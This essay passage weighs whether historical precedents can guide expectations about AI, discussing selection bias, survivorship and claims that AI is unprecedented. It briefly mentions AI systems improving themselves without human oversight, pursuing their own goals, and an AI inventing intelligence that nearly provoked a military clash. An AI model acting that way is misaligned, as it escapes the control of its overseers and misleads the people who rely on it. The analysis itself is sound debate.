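But steady technical progress can have abrupt effects when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but they could not affect Atlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. AI could cross a similar threshold in reliability. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a 100-step job without error 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it does so 90 per cent of the time, and an employer might stop checking its work.

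### Who chooses the precedents?

The AI Impacts researchers at least say which way their selection leans, whereas people in public debate seldom explain why they chose one precedent over another. Tooze objects that historical comparisons console people because they already know the ending, and his objection applies well beyond the Manhattan Project. In *What times are these?*, he similarly doubts economic policy promises "vouchsafed by historical examples".

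People's interests also affect which precedents they choose. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of big technology companies, writes that AI's promoters favour comparisons with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. Both projects succeeded with lavish government support, so these comparisons can make anyone who wants to restrain AI companies look unpatriotic.

If a speaker could find three precedents that ended well whatever the historical record looked like, hearing them should not change anyone's mind. But a precedent chosen for comfort may still pass Bartha's test, so a critic has to examine what caused its outcome as well as the speaker's motives. Tooze's charge that people choose precedents for comfort does not fit those who warn about AI, since they choose horses, Neanderthals and the Aztecs because those stories end badly.

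Brianna Rosen, who directs the Oxford Programme for Cyber Technology Policy, argued in October 2026 that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI because of its speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and lack of accountability, according to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. The reporter adds that reassuring comparisons give a "false sense of security". Speed is a serious difference, but one of Rosen's own examples, if accurate, resembles the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983. She said that American forces had been ready to board a ship, at the risk of a clash with China, before officials realised that AI had invented the intelligence behind the operation. She also proposes old remedies, namely stronger government oversight and pressure from journalists and the public.

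### Survivors and claims of exception

Makrehchi argues that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because new institutions eventually made each one governable. Makrehchi expects AI's ordinary effects to be manageable too, but not necessarily its worst ones.

The list of past transitions includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Makrehchi writes that states and markets absorbed it. European states did, but the Aztec and Inca empires fell, and disease and conquest killed most of the native population. If a shock hits ten societies and four collapse without leaving records, historians will find only the six that adapted.

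Surviving smaller shocks can also make people careless about larger ones. Once dams stop the ordinary floods, people build on the flood plain, and a rare great flood does far more damage than it would have before the dams.

Makrehchi also suggests five signs that AI was breaking with the past:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight.
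- Harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
- Within months, AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law.

These signs are useful because people can look for them without first agreeing on a precedent. At present they are mixed. Shortages of computing power still slow AI research, which suggests continuity, but the agent incidents of 2026 raise doubts about safeguards. The last sign is hard to interpret because Makrehchi counts adaptation "within years" as continuity. British workers waited more than 60 years for votes and schools, so it is unclear whether the Industrial Revolution would count as continuity or a break by that standard.

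People who say that AI is unlike anything before it are making a claim that earlier generations often made about their own inventions. In 1858 the American writers Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick declared that old hostilities between nations could not survive the telegraph. Hanson recalled the dotcom boom, when investors believed that the old rules no longer applied. American technology shares then lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002. Claims of a break with the past are sometimes right, as they were about nuclear weapons in 1945, but their record is a good reason to ask for evidence that AI is different.

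Calling AI unprecedented also doesn't support any particular forecast. If nothing in the past bears on AI, there is no more reason to expect disaster than abundance or very little change. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by arguing from causes, but people learned about those causes from past cases too. Even if an AI system that pursues its own goals has no close precedent, the companies that build it still borrow money and compete for customers, and the governments that might regulate it still depend on taxes. As long as people run these companies and governments, the history of such institutions remains good evidence of how they will behave.
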